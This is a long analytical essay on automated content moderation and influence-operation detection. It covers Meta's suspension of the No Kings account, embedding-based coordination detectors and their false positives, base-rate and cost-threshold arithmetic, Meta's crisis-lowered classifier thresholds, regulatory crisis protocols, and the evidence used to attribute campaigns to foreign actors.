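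Meta's automated protections made this kind of error on October 17, 2026, while the No Kings Coalition, which organises protests against President Trump, was holding a national day of action to encourage early voting in the midterm elections. By the coalition's count, millions of people attended nearly 3,000 events. According to the open letter that the No Kings Coalition (2026) sent to Meta's chief executive two days later, Meta suspended the coalition's Instagram account at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, at the height of the events. The page disappeared, the administrators could not log in, and they heard nothing from Meta for about 90 minutes.

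The page became visible again at 3:03 p.m., and Meta admitted in an email that it had been wrong to take the account offline. But the administrators still could not use it until 5:41 p.m., according to the letter, or 5:33 p.m., according to press reports. The organisers lost their main Instagram account for about four hours on the day they most needed it. That afternoon, the coalition demanded that Meta make sure this never happened again to any account (DeFrank, 2026, *No Kings Instagram Account Disappears Amid Nationwide Trump Protests*).

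Meta gave two explanations for the suspension. On the Saturday, Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, said that unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting had triggered the automated systems, and that the suspension was clearly an error. The organisers rejected this explanation, saying they had shared only a handful of updates and some livestreams, according to NefoGO's *Meta Apologizes After Automated Error Suspends Voting Rights Protest Group on Instagram*.

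On the Sunday, Stone gave a different account, which Bloomberg reported in Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026). He said engineers had found that the account's reading activity triggered the suspension. A tool built on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had been opening profiles, posts and hashtags in bursts at roughly four times the normal rate. Stone said these requests resembled "automated bot traffic rather than an ordinary human browsing our systems". He did not say in his statement which tool it was, who was running it or what it was for.

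The second explanation fits the organisers' reply better than the first, because an account can read a great deal while posting very little. If it is right, the system correctly detected a machine but drew the wrong conclusion about the account's owner, whereas under the first explanation it mistook busy people for a machine. Such misjudgements of owners are likely to become more common as ordinary users hand routine work to AI tools. A volunteer in the flooded valley might ask one to go through every post with the river's name and list the closed roads, which would produce this sort of traffic.

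Meta's response also did not match the signal. If the problem was a tool opening pages too quickly, Meta could have slowed or refused its requests and left the page up. Instead, it enforced a rule about reading pages by stopping an organisation from publishing.

In its letter, the coalition said Meta's public comments did not sufficiently explain the suspension or the delay in correcting it. It asked eight questions, including which policy the account had allegedly broken, whether Meta would release its enforcement logs and how far AI agents were involved in running the automated systems. It also asked why the hashtag #NoKings had stopped showing new content on Instagram's desktop site for part of the afternoon. That would be a separate fault from the suspension, and Meta's explanation about reading speed would not account for it.

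Several of the questions concerned contact between Meta and the Trump administration. Five Democratic senators and 14 state attorneys general later also pressed Meta for answers, and the attorneys general asked whether human reviewers had been involved. According to IANS's *Meta faces scrutiny over political speech* (2026), nobody has shown that Meta targeted the group for its views or that the administration influenced the suspension. IANS's *US Senators press Meta over No Kings* (2026) reports that the Oversight Board also criticised Meta's handling of the account.

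Meta and the coalition also disagree about how the page was restored, and the published facts are consistent with both accounts. Stone said that an automated review found the error after about an hour and restored the page. If so, the system corrected itself fairly quickly, though not quickly enough for a one-day event. The coalition says that Meta acted only after intense public backlash, in which case an unknown person in the same position would have waited longer.

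### Similar wording

Software can also judge an account by what it posts. A common method converts each message into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists, even across languages. The software can then find accounts that keep making the same point in different words. This is more useful than searching for identical text because campaigns can easily vary their wording, timing and links.

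Outsiders rarely know for certain which accounts belong to an operation, so it is hard to measure how many innocent accounts this method flags. Antonakaki and Ioannidis avoided this problem by inventing operations. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast to subscribers. The messages dated from March to August 2025, and the channels covered the wars between Israel and Hamas and between Israel and Iran. The researchers then added fictional channels to the data, without posting anything on Telegram.

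Each invented campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels. Every channel copied the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four that pushed the campaign's story. Some of the stories were about made-up organisations. Others were vague rumours, such as that a new humanitarian corridor was about to open. People in a war zone pass on claims like that without anyone's encouragement.

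The detector counted a match whenever two channels published posts with very similar embeddings within six hours. It then adjusted for how much each channel posted:

w = c / √(n₁ × n₂)

Here c is the number of matches, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of original posts by the two channels. A channel's suspicion score is the sum of its five highest values of w. Adjusting for the number of posts matters because news outlets covering the same war publish many similar posts. Two outlets with 2,000 posts each and 100 matches get a w of only 0.05. Without the adjustment, large ordinary channels ranked above the campaign.

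The same adjustment could disadvantage small channels in a local emergency. Suppose two village channels each publish 20 posts on the night of the flood, and ten pairs of posts match because both channels reworded the same bulletins. Their w would be 0.5, ten times that of the two large outlets.

To compare errors, the researchers set the threshold for each campaign at the level that caught 80 per cent of its channels, then counted the ordinary channels above it. In loud campaigns, where each channel made four campaign posts a day, the embedding method wrongly flagged at most 0.3 per cent of ordinary channels. In a quiet campaign, where each channel made the campaign's point once a day in its own voice, catching 80 per cent of the channels meant wrongly flagging 16.6 per cent of ordinary ones.

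If all 195 real channels were active, catching eight out of ten campaign channels would mean flagging about 32 innocent ones. An analyst with time to check only the ten highest-scoring channels would do even worse, since on average fewer than one of them belonged to the quiet campaign. By one standard measure the detector looked good, ranking a random campaign channel above a random ordinary one 87 per cent of the time, but the ordinary channels most similar to one another scored higher than the campaign channels.

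The errors also fell unevenly by political perspective:

| Type of ordinary channel | Wrongly flagged (quiet campaign, embedding method) |
|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% |
| Aggregators of open-source war reports | 29% |
| Aligned with Iran and its allies | 27% |
| Pro-Russian | 16% |
| Palestinian or Arab | 2% |
| Israeli | 0% |

A cruder method, which compared words instead of meanings, produced a different pattern. During the first two weeks of the war between Israel and Iran, it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5 per cent) and 56 per cent of the aggregators, but 8 per cent of the Palestinian or Arab channels. The researchers treat the rates for small groups as only indicative, and they assigned the political labels by hand. Aggregators fared badly under both methods. The channels most at risk were those that relay the same agencies or echo one another, and neither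 practice shows who controls a channel.

The test behind these figures was generous in one respect, because the researchers already knew which channels belonged to a campaign and could set the threshold to catch 80 per cent of it. The test may be unrepresentative in other respects, since real operations often use older accounts and build up an audience over months.

In a second experiment, Antonakaki and Ioannidis put the campaigns into a simulated Telegram with 100 ordinary channels run by a language model, and no detector worked there. At the 80 per cent setting, the embedding method flagged between 62 and 72 of the 120 ordinary channels. The simulated channels all reacted to the same news in the same model's style, and their typical similarity score was about 40 times higher than that of the real ones. The researchers warn that the variety among ordinary channels, which now makes campaigns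 stand out, may shrink as more people write with AI.

Some ordinary channels in the simulation believed the campaign's posts and repeated the claim in their own words. Such channels accounted for 11 of the 64 to 66 ordinary channels that the detector flagged in the two runs with a reworded story. A platform that acted on these flags would punish some of the campaign's audience along with its authors.

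### Narrative monitoring in Britain

Governments use similar methods to follow a narrative across many accounts. In Britain, the Counter Disinformation Unit, then part of the digital policy department, studied public posts about subjects such as the pandemic and could refer them to the platforms. It bought some of its analysis from Logically, a company that used AI to search social media for false and misleading claims.

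The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch criticised the arrangement in *Ministry of Truth* (2023), drawing on official documents and on files that people had obtained about themselves. It said the unit, its contractor and other government teams had collected lawful criticism of pandemic policy by politicians, academics and journalists and put it in reports about disinformation. None of these critics hid their identity.

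The government replied that the unit followed narratives and trends in public information and had never monitored individuals. It also said the unit did not refer posts by journalists or politicians to platforms, and that platforms decided for themselves whether a post broke their rules.

A report on a narrative can also become a record of the people who spread it, because it needs examples and somebody wrote each one. If an analyst searches for posts saying that the official figures on a dam's safety are wrong, the results will include an engineer who has checked the figures, a resident who distrusts the operator and perhaps a hostile account. All three express the same narrative. The analyst may have no interest in them as individuals, but their names still end up in a government file about disinformation.

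The government's safeguard was also narrower than the complaint. It applied to referrals to platforms but not to inclusion in reports, and it protected journalists and politicians but not academics or ordinary residents. The government renamed the unit the National Security Online Information Team later in 2023.

### Language models as reviewers

Until recently, human reviewers often checked posts that software had flagged, at least when the case was difficult or the user appealed. Meta is now giving much of that work to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The model receives the post and the platform's rules and returns a decision.

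Meta announced more advanced AI enforcement systems in March 2026. According to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026), language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June, and Meta aimed to automate at least 90 per cent in some categories by the end of the year. The No Kings suspension happened during this shift, but Meta attributes it to a network security system that reacted to traffic, so it is not evidence about the shift. Critics who cite the two together are right that both remove people from the process, but the errors have different causes.

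A language model can usually distinguish "the dam has gone" from "has the dam gone? I can't reach my mother", which a speed rule cannot do and a bot score hardly can. It can also recognise when someone quotes a claim to correct it. But like a human reviewer, it cannot tell from a post whether an unconfirmed claim is true, or whether a frightened resident or a paid operator wrote it.

Meta says that, on average, its new systems make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10 per cent more violations. These are relative figures, so they do not give the error rate. If human reviewers got 100 decisions in every 1,000 wrong, the models would get 87 wrong. If the models also made 15 per cent more decisions, the total number of mistakes would be about the same, because 1.15 × 0.87 is about 1. An average can also hide large differences between languages and subjects, or between ordinary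 days and emergencies.

There is little independent evidence either way. In October 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that Wallace cites, found that platforms had disclosed little about how their automated systems work or how they test them. It called relying on these systems as the main form of oversight during an election "an untested proposition".

Complaints from users are also not enough to show whether newer AI moderation models wrongly ban more accounts. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a couple in Portugal who taught English to nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged their accounts for fraud and deception. They appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told them they could not ask for another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans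 and let humans hear appeals. But Meta said that its older tools, not the new models, had banned all five of the accounts the New York Times asked about. If so, those cases show the harm wrongful bans do but are not evidence about the new models.

Some of Meta's own staff think the change is going badly. Employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the AI systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and remove posts they should leave up. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises their account. The employees also said that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected, and that whole teams had disappeared. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the Guardian's report that some remaining "skeleton teams" had lost half or two-thirds of their people. Meta rejected the criticism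 and repeated its figures.

The staff have seen the systems at work, but they are also watching colleagues lose their jobs, and they describe individual failures rather than how often the systems fail. Their point about languages is still plausible. In a complaint during Brazil's presidential election, Lula's campaign cited a comment that called his opponent a "futuro presidiário", a future prisoner. Meta's automatic translation rendered the phrase as "future president". This was an error in translation, not moderation, but a reviewer who relied on it would have mistaken an insult for an endorsement.

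Human review also had serious problems. Heer points out that looking at the worst material on the internet all day harmed moderators psychologically, and that both people and machines struggle at Meta's size. Unlike a model, reviewers also cannot read thousands of posts in the first hour of a flood.

People can still review a small number of unusual cases quickly. Meta promised Brazil's electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. The No Kings Coalition asked for human review within one hour of any automated action on content about the midterms. A resident suspended for sharing a flood warning would need review just as quickly, but has no campaign or court to request it for them.

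## How the alarm threshold is set and what a crisis does to it

Every check described so far needs a threshold, which someone at the platform has to choose. Lowering it catches more operators but also more ordinary people, and how bad that tradeoff is depends largely on how rare operators are among everyone posting.

### Five hundred operators in a million accounts

Suppose the storm covers a whole region and one million accounts post that night. Five hundred of them, or 0.05 per cent, belong to an influence operation. This share is the base rate. The detector's recall is 80 per cent, so it finds 400 of the 500.

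The detector also flags some of the other 999,500 accounts, and the share of these that it flags is the false positive rate. At a rate of 0.3 per cent, it wrongly flags about 3,000 accounts, so only 400 of the 3,400 flagged accounts are operators, a precision of about 12 per cent. At 16.6 per cent, it wrongly flags about 166,000, and precision falls to about 0.24 per cent, or one operator in every 416 flagged accounts. Both rates come from the Telegram experiments of Antonakaki and Ioannidis, which dealt with channels rather than personal accounts, so they only illustrate the arithmetic.

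With base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f, the general formula is:

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

When b is tiny, the share of alarms that are wrong depends largely on f. A detector that wrongly flags only 0.3 per cent of ordinary accounts is still wrong in about seven in eight of its alarms. For half its alarms to be right at the same recall, it could wrongly flag only 1 ordinary account in 2,500, and for four in five to be right, only 1 in 10,000.

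During the storm, nobody at the platform knows that there are 500 operators. If there were only 50, precision at the lower false positive rate would be about 1.3 per cent, and if there were none, every alarm would be false, however high the threshold.

Human review helps only while there are few enough alarms to check. At five minutes an account, checking 3,400 accounts in one working day would take about 35 reviewers, and checking the 166,000 would take more than 1,700.

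### What each error costs

Whether one right alarm in eight is good enough depends on what the platform does next. Decision theory has a rule for this. Let p be the probability that an account belongs to an operation, given everything the platform knows about it. Let C_wrong be the cost of acting against an ordinary account, and C_miss the cost of not acting against an operator's.

If the platform acts, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_wrong. If it holds back, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

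p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_wrong

which rearranges to

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

If wrongly banning a resident is as harmful as leaving a hostile operator's account up, the platform should ban any account that is more likely than not to be an operator's. If a wrongful ban during a flood does 20 units of harm and leaving an operator's account up does 5, the platform should ban an account only when the probability that it is an operator's is above 20/(20 + 5), or 0.8.

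The threshold for a label reading "unconfirmed" is much lower. The label might do 0.3 units of harm to a wrongly labelled resident. It is also less effective against a real operator, preventing perhaps 3 of the 5 units of harm, so C_miss for a label is 3. The threshold is then 0.3/3.3, or about 0.09.

Banning all 3,400 flagged accounts would prevent 400 × 5 = 2,000 units of harm and cause 3,000 × 20 = 60,000. Labelling them all would prevent 1,200 units and cause 900. The same alarm can therefore be enough to justify a label but far from enough to justify a ban. At the higher false positive rate, even labelling would cause about 50,000 units of harm to prevent 1,200.

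The 0.8 threshold is too low if the platform could use a label instead. Compared with a label, a ban prevents 2 more units of harm if the account is an operator's and causes 19.7 more if it isn't. The ban is the better choice only when the probability that the account is an operator's is above 19.7/21.7, or about 0.91. This calculation applies the second part of the proportionality test, that a measure should restrict no more than its aim needs.

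The values assigned to the harm of a wrongful ban and of a missed hostile account are invented, and no platform has an established figure for the harm of silencing a frightened person. But the threshold depends only on the ratio between the two values, so a platform that bans accounts at a given probability has already implicitly chosen a ratio.

The rule also applies to each account, while precision is an average over all flagged accounts. Suppose engineers lower the threshold to catch 50 more operators, and the false positive rate rises from 0.3 to 1 per cent. Overall precision falls to about 4 per cent, but the newly flagged accounts include 50 operators and about 7,000 ordinary people, a precision of 0.7 per cent. The 0.7 per cent figure is the relevant one for judging whether the change was worthwhile.

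### What a crisis changes

In a crisis, ordinary people behave more alike, which raises the false positive rate even if the threshold stays the same. In the Telegram data, messages about Gaza and Iran reached 10,201 on June 13, 2025, the first day of the war between Israel and Iran, about ten times that summer's daily median. Posts that at least four channels forwarded were 61 per cent more common that summer than in the spring, while the number that at least two forwarded hardly changed, so more channels were forwarding the same few posts.

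A crisis weakens some detectors more than others. In the first two weeks of the war, the method that compared words ranked a random campaign channel above a random ordinary one 81 per cent of the time. In a calmer fortnight, the figure for reworded campaigns was 86 to 93 per cent. The embedding method still ranked all channels in loud campaigns above all ordinary ones.

Real operations may also become more common, because a frightened public is a good target. That would raise the base rate and make each alarm more likely to be correct. The table shows the effect of a hypothetical tenfold rise in either quantity, with recall still at 80 per cent.

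| Situation | Operators among one million | False positive rate | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 500 | 0.3% | 400 | 3,000 | 12% |
| Residents act more alike | 500 | 3% | 400 | 30,000 | 1.3% |
| More operators | 5,000 | 0.3% | 4,000 | 3,000 | 57% |
| Both | 5,000 | 3% | 4,000 | 30,000 | 12% |

When correct and false flags both rise tenfold, precision is the same as before. A manager watching only precision would conclude that the detector was working well, even though it was flagging ten times as many innocent people.

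Delay also does more harm in a crisis. Of the forwards that Antonakaki and Ioannidis recorded that summer, a tenth came within two minutes of the original post and half within about two hours. At that pace, a reviewer who takes two hours over a false evacuation order acts after half of the forwards have been sent. The greater harm raises C_miss in the cost rule. If C_miss rises from 5 to 20 and nothing else changes, the threshold for a ban drops from 0.8 to 0.5.

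But C_wrong also rises, because a ban harms a resident more during a flood than at an ordinary time. If both values triple, the threshold stays at 0.8.

### The argument over lowering thresholds

The argument for lowering the threshold in an emergency is that people may be harmed while a platform waits for its usual standard of evidence. Hostile campaigns may be more common then and do more damage per hour, and there are too few reviewers to catch what the software lets through.

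The arithmetic supports part of this. Before any evidence, the odds that an account belongs to the operation are 1 to 1,999. For a ban at costs of 20 and 5, its behaviour must be about 8,000 times more likely from an operator than from an ordinary person. With 5,000 operators in the million, about 800 times is enough. If operators really are ten times as common, the platform can accept evidence a tenth as strong.

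The evidence for a campaign also gets weaker in a crisis, because everyone is posting the same things. A score that favoured a campaign by 8,000 to 1 last week might favour it by only 50 to 1 tonight, and the right threshold would then be higher than usual. Whether the weaker evidence outweighs the reasons for lowering the threshold has to be measured, and a platform that lowers it on principle has not done so.

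Reviewers could estimate the true precision fairly quickly by checking 200 flagged accounts drawn at random. At five minutes each, this would take about 17 hours of work, or one hour for 17 people. If the true precision were 12 per cent, the estimate would usually be within about five percentage points of it. Reviewers would miss convincing fakes, so the estimate would be somewhat low, but it would easily be precise enough to distinguish 12 per cent from 57 per cent.

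Lowering thresholds therefore makes most sense for measures that do little harm when wrong, such as labels, a pause before forwarding or referral for human review. The case for lowering them is much weaker for bans and network takedowns, since a crisis makes both the mistakes and their consequences worse.

### Meta's thresholds after October 7, 2023

The main documented case of a platform lowering its thresholds in a crisis concerns Meta's software for finding hateful and violent posts, which does not look for influence operations.

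After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram. According to Purnell, Schechner and Horwitz (2023), in *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Wall Street Journal), managers tightened the automatic filters, then tightened them again for the Palestinian territories alone. According to Shtaya (2023), in *How Meta’s platforms normalize anti-Palestinian racism*, Meta lowered the certainty its software needed to remove an inflammatory comment from the normal 80 per cent to 40 per cent for Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt and the occupied Palestinian territory, and later to 25 per cent for the Palestinian territory only.

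If those percentages were true probabilities, each would imply a judgment about how bad a wrong removal is compared with a missed violation. At a threshold of 80 per cent, a wrong removal would be four times as bad as a missed violation. At 40 per cent, a missed violation would be one and a half times as bad as a wrong removal, and at 25 per cent it would be three times as bad. Three in four comments scored at exactly 25 per cent would not be violations.

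It is doubtful that the scores were true probabilities. Engineers can check scores against past cases, for example by confirming that reviewers found violations in 80 per cent of comments that scored 80. That check is valid only while new comments resemble old ones, and Meta was seeing five to ten times the usual number of comments in the region.

Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports that Meta explained the Palestinian figure by saying that more comments from there broke its rules, so it needed a lower threshold to match its results elsewhere. This doesn't follow from the cost rule. If more comments from one place break the rules, more will score above 40 per cent, and the software will remove more without any change to the threshold. A separate threshold makes sense only if a missed comment from that place does more harm, if a wrong removal there does less,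 or if violations there score too low.

The last is quite possible, since Purnell, Schechner and Horwitz report that Meta's tools had trouble with Palestinian Arabic. But software that reads a dialect badly will also give middling scores to harmless comments, and a threshold of 25 per cent removes those too. Meta seems to have aimed to leave up a similar amount of hateful comment in each region. To do so, it treated an ordinary Palestinian more strictly than an ordinary Egyptian whose comment had the same score.

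Shtaya reports that Meta was not using its Hebrew hostile speech classifier on Instagram comments at all, because it had too little data. The choice of threshold therefore had no effect on those comments.

Some of Meta's staff objected at the time. The BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* quotes internal messages in which an engineer worried about "introducing a new bias into the system against Palestinian users". Meta confirmed the change to the BBC and said a "spike in hateful content" from the Palestinian territories had made it necessary. It also said it had since reversed the measures it took at the start of the war, but did not say when.

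The Oversight Board examined the lowered thresholds in two decisions of December 2023. Its summary lists four affected classifiers, for violent and graphic content, hate speech, violence and incitement, and bullying and harassment. Meta told the Board that the changes applied to content from Israel and Gaza in all languages. Press reports differ somewhat, listing five places and a separate Palestinian figure. Meta said it had put safety first after an exceptional surge in violent content, when it might not have had enough human reviewers. The change made Meta less likely to miss violations but more likely to remove innocent posts.

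In the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* case, Meta's software removed an Instagram video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the Gaza hospital. It then rejected the user's appeal, also without human review, because the classifier's confidence score was high. After the Board took the case, Meta conceded that it could not tell whether the video broke its rules and restored it behind a warning screen.

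The Board held that the removal was wrong and that too little human oversight in a crisis leads to such errors. It said only that the lower threshold "may have" made matters worse. This caution seems right, because a post with a high score might have been removed under the old threshold too. The appeal was arguably the bigger failure, because reviewing the same score again adds no information and so can't correct a mistake that the score caused.

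The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary and proportionate restrictions. But it objected to erring on the side of removal when people are documenting possible war crimes, and pointed out that such removals can keep people on the ground from getting information they need for their safety.

Meta's systems keep banks of known videos and automatically delete matching copies. Meta stopped issuing "strikes", the penalty points that lead to suspensions, for these deletions. Under the cost rule, this reduces C_wrong, which makes a lower threshold easier to defend. The Board thought the change helped but did not go far enough, because the post was still removed.

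The other decision, the Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, concerned a fixed rule rather than a score, but shows how quickly a crisis setting can go out of date. In the first days Meta removed every video of the kidnappings, partly because people might use them to celebrate the attack, and the Board agreed with the removals. Then the families began sharing the same videos to draw attention to the hostages. Meta made an exception around October 20 for a limited set of accounts guaranteed extra human review, and extended it to everyone on November 16. The Board found that Meta should have moved faster.

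On December 11, the classifier thresholds were still below their level of October 6. The Board had made no formal recommendations, as Meta noted in a reply reported by PBS, so the company did not have to change them. There is no public count of how many innocent posts the lower thresholds removed. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of censorship from more than 60 countries, but the cases are not necessarily representative, and the review does not separate the effect of the thresholds from that of Meta's other rules.

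Meta's change is only indirect evidence about operation detectors. A comment classifier scores wording, and a threat is still a threat when a thousand other people are posting, whereas a coordination detector scores similarity, which also rises among innocent people in a crisis. Lowering its threshold then would probably cause more false alarms than Meta's change did, though no platform has published the figures that would show this.

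### Crisis protocols

The Board used the Al-Shifa case to repeat its call for a principled and transparent framework for moderation in crises. Regulators have since started writing their own rules, but none of the protocols so far specifies how certain a platform must be before it acts.

In early 2026, the European Commission was still preparing a protocol to help authorities coordinate on large-scale or cross-border information manipulation, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. Britain is further along. In its 2026 statement *Crisis response protocol*, the communications regulator Ofcom sets out measures for large or high-risk platforms, which will take effect after a parliamentary process. Each platform should write down the signs it will use to recognise a crisis, have a response team ready, and review its conduct afterwards.

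Several groups, including the think tank Demos, asked Ofcom to define the "significant increase" in illegal content that marks a crisis. Ofcom declined to set a universal figure because normal volumes differ between services, and told platforms to learn their own baselines. That is reasonable for a volume of content, but Ofcom also lets platforms set the threshold for acting against a post or an account.

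Ofcom recognises that a platform might put speed before accuracy and wrongly remove more religious, political and journalistic posts. It concludes that "a higher risk of false positives is likely to be proportionate", because crises are rare and the harm from illegal content during one can be very serious. It adds that it is not recommending speed over accuracy. The argument supports some increase in errors but sets no upper limit, so a rise from 3,000 wrongly flagged people to either 4,000 or 166,000 would count as "higher".

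Under the protocol, a platform should end its crisis response when the crisis is over, or after 90 days at the latest, and then analyse what it did. It need not publish the analysis, though Ofcom can ask for it. By December 11, 2023, Meta had kept its thresholds lowered for 65 days, so a 90-day limit would not yet have required it to restore them.

Ofcom also refused to cover environmental disasters with no direct link to illegal content, or false claims that are not themselves illegal. A rumour about a dam would normally fall outside the protocol. But foreign interference is on the list of illegal harms, so a platform that mistakes the residents' posts for a foreign operation could apply the crisis rules to a rumour they were never meant to cover.

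One sign Ofcom suggests platforms might watch for is a rise in the violations their own moderation finds. In the storm, a detector that wrongly flagged 30,000 accounts instead of 3,000 would make foreign interference appear to have grown many times over. If the platform lowered its threshold in response, it would flag still more accounts and the crisis would seem to deepen. A platform can avoid this by still counting violations at the old threshold when it acts on a new one, and by having people check a sample before it treats the rise as real.

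## Deciding that a hostile actor is behind it

Suppose the platform's reviewers examine the accounts that scored highest on the night of the flood and find thirty that use invented names and act together. The reviewers still don't know who runs the accounts. It could be a foreign intelligence service, a marketing firm working for one, a local politician's supporters, or someone who builds up accounts on popular subjects and then sells them.

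Attribution moves from the accounts to the people who control them, then to whoever pays those people, and sometimes to a government. Each step needs its own evidence. The thirty accounts break the rules on false identity no matter who is paying, so a moderator who only wants to remove them can stop early. A minister who wants to accuse another country has to trace the accounts to its government.

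### Servers, logins and payments

Shared infrastructure is among the strongest evidence, because strangers rarely share it by accident. Viginum, the French agency that looks for foreign digital interference, used it against Portal Kombat, a network of pro-Russian news sites that numbered 193 when the agency first mapped it. In its activity report for 2024, Viginum (2025) says it found that TigerWeb, a Russian web development company based in Crimea, was directly involved in creating and running the sites. This identifies a company, which is far more than most investigations achieve, but not the company's client, if there was one.

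Platforms can also see the internet addresses, devices and login patterns behind each account. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) draws on her years analysing takedowns at the Stanford Internet Observatory. She writes that such data might give a platform confidence that a network operated from China, but did not always show who ran it or whether the Chinese government directed it.

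Login data can also link innocent people. Two hundred evacuees in a school gym may all post from one internet address because they share the school's Wi-Fi, and mobile networks often put many customers behind a shared address. A match on the device itself is stronger evidence, though a family may share a phone.

Payment records can reveal who funds an operation. In September 2017 Facebook traced about 3,000 advertisements, costing roughly $100,000, to fake accounts that probably operated from Russia, and later confirmed that the buyers paid for some of them in roubles. Careful operators hide such evidence. According to the American indictment of the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg company behind that campaign, its staff rented servers in the United States to disguise their location and opened PayPal accounts with stolen American identities. An investigator who checked only one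 kind of record might have taken them for Americans.

An account's history can also mislead, because people buy and sell accounts. *The Authenticity Assessment* (Grégoire, 2021), a guide for the Brussels research group EU DisinfoLab, describes Spanish accounts that people traded on internet forums before the accounts turned political. The place where someone opened such an account may have nothing to do with its present owner.

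### Behaviour and motive

Outside researchers usually have to work from what accounts do in public. Grégoire lists signs of a false identity, such as profile pictures that are computer-generated or taken from strangers, names that follow a pattern, and sudden changes of language. One network he cites used the names of dead people and defunct organisations. He stresses that such signs prove nothing alone, since some people do post in three alphabets, and he calls the work "a world of false positives, misleads and second guessing". A sign becomes persuasive when it is unusual and several connected accounts share it.

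An account's behaviour can reveal more than identity tricks do. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) compared 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to the Internet Research Agency with about 12,000 ordinary users. It ignored what people wrote and modelled only the sequence of their actions, such as opening a thread, replying or waiting. The best classifier reached an F1 of 0.949, averaged over the two groups, compared with 0.912 for a method based on the text. An account's first three actions alone gave an F1 of 0.914.

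The agency's staff tended to open several threads quickly, rarely replied to anyone and sometimes vanished for days. They posted again within a minute 25.2 per cent of the time, against 12.8 per cent for ordinary users. A resident who joins a forum to warn people about a dam may do all of this too. The classifier learned the habits of one organisation, and 18 of that organisation's 99 accounts behaved much more like ordinary users than the rest did. A match therefore means an account behaves as those employees did, which is a reason to look further.

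The staff were busiest between 12:00 and 14:00 UTC. Schneider and colleagues read this as an effort to reach Americans early in the day. But it was also mid-afternoon in St Petersburg, when people in an office would be at work anyway, so the timing fits either explanation.

Motive is the weakest evidence, although people often cite it first. Suppose a hostile state is behind one viral rumour in fifty, and every rumour it spreads serves its interests. Bad news about a government usually pleases its enemies, so perhaps half of the rumours that arise on their own also serve the state's interests. Learning that a rumour does so then raises the probability of the state's involvement from 2 per cent to about 4. Similarly, a foreign broadcaster's coverage of the dam story is weak evidence of a campaign, because the broadcaster would cover any embarrassing story.

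### France's four criteria

France has written its standard for attribution into law. At a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, an official admitted that people, including some in the administration, had used terms in this field rather indiscriminately. The decree that created Viginum in 2021 is more exact. Foreign digital interference requires all four of the following:

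1. There is potential harm to the fundamental interests of the nation.
2. The content is manifestly inaccurate or misleading.
3. Someone spreads it, or means to spread it, in a way that is artificial or automated, massive and deliberate.
4. A foreign state or a foreign non-state entity is directly or indirectly involved.

A false report that a dam has burst could meet the first two criteria, since it might send families onto flooded roads. The fourth is broad enough that an overzealous analyst might apply it to a foreign broadcaster or a group of emigrants. The third criterion is therefore the residents' main protection, because their sharing is massive but not artificial. However, software that detects coordination tends to misjudge whether sharing is artificial during a crisis.

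The second criterion has no equivalent in Meta's rules, which apply whether or not a claim is true. It protects people who spread an accurate warning, but it also requires the analyst to find out whether the dam is standing before reaching a verdict.

Viginum reports 259 inauthentic phenomena and tied 174 of them to foreign interference, so about a third did not lead to that finding. The agency's report seems to give these as figures for 2024, whereas *Contre les ingérences, pour un nouveau bouclier démocratique, français et européen* (2026), from the Haut-commissariat à la stratégie et au plan, the government's planning body, gives them as totals since 2021, but the proportion is the same either way.

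Before the French municipal elections of March 2026, a network of websites and fake accounts attacked the left-wing party La France Insoumise and several of its candidates. Viginum named the operation Rokh Solis and concluded that it met all four criteria. The agency's deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, described the evidence in an interview with Pédech (2026), in *Ingérences numériques étrangères*. Some sites had Hebrew characters in their metadata, some accounts were in Israel, and some accounts had shared posts associated with ELNET, a pro-Israel organisation.

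The third item is weak, because ELNET's sincere supporters share its posts too. The first two are stronger, and together they make an operator in Israel likely. Dhiver said the operation might also share features with the work of Blackcore, an Israeli company that sells online influence, but that Viginum could not trace a sponsor from open sources. Viginum didn't have to, since a foreign non-state entity is enough to meet the fourth criterion. The finding therefore supports attributing the operation to an actor in Israel, but not to the Israeli government.

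The criteria also do not require a political motive, so an operation can count as interference without being hostile in the ordinary sense. Dhiver described foreigners who post sensational material about France purely for advertising revenue and often meet every criterion. By contrast, she treated the campaigning of President Trump's movement for European candidates as influence outside her agency's remit, because it is done openly.

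### The Breakout Scale

Who runs an operation and whether it matters are separate questions. Ben Nimmo, an investigator who has worked for Graphika, Meta and OpenAI, proposed a way of answering the second in *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution. He ranked operations by how far their material travels:

1. It stays within one community on one platform.
2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without leaving one community on each.
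3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media outside social media pick it up.
5. Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It prompts a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

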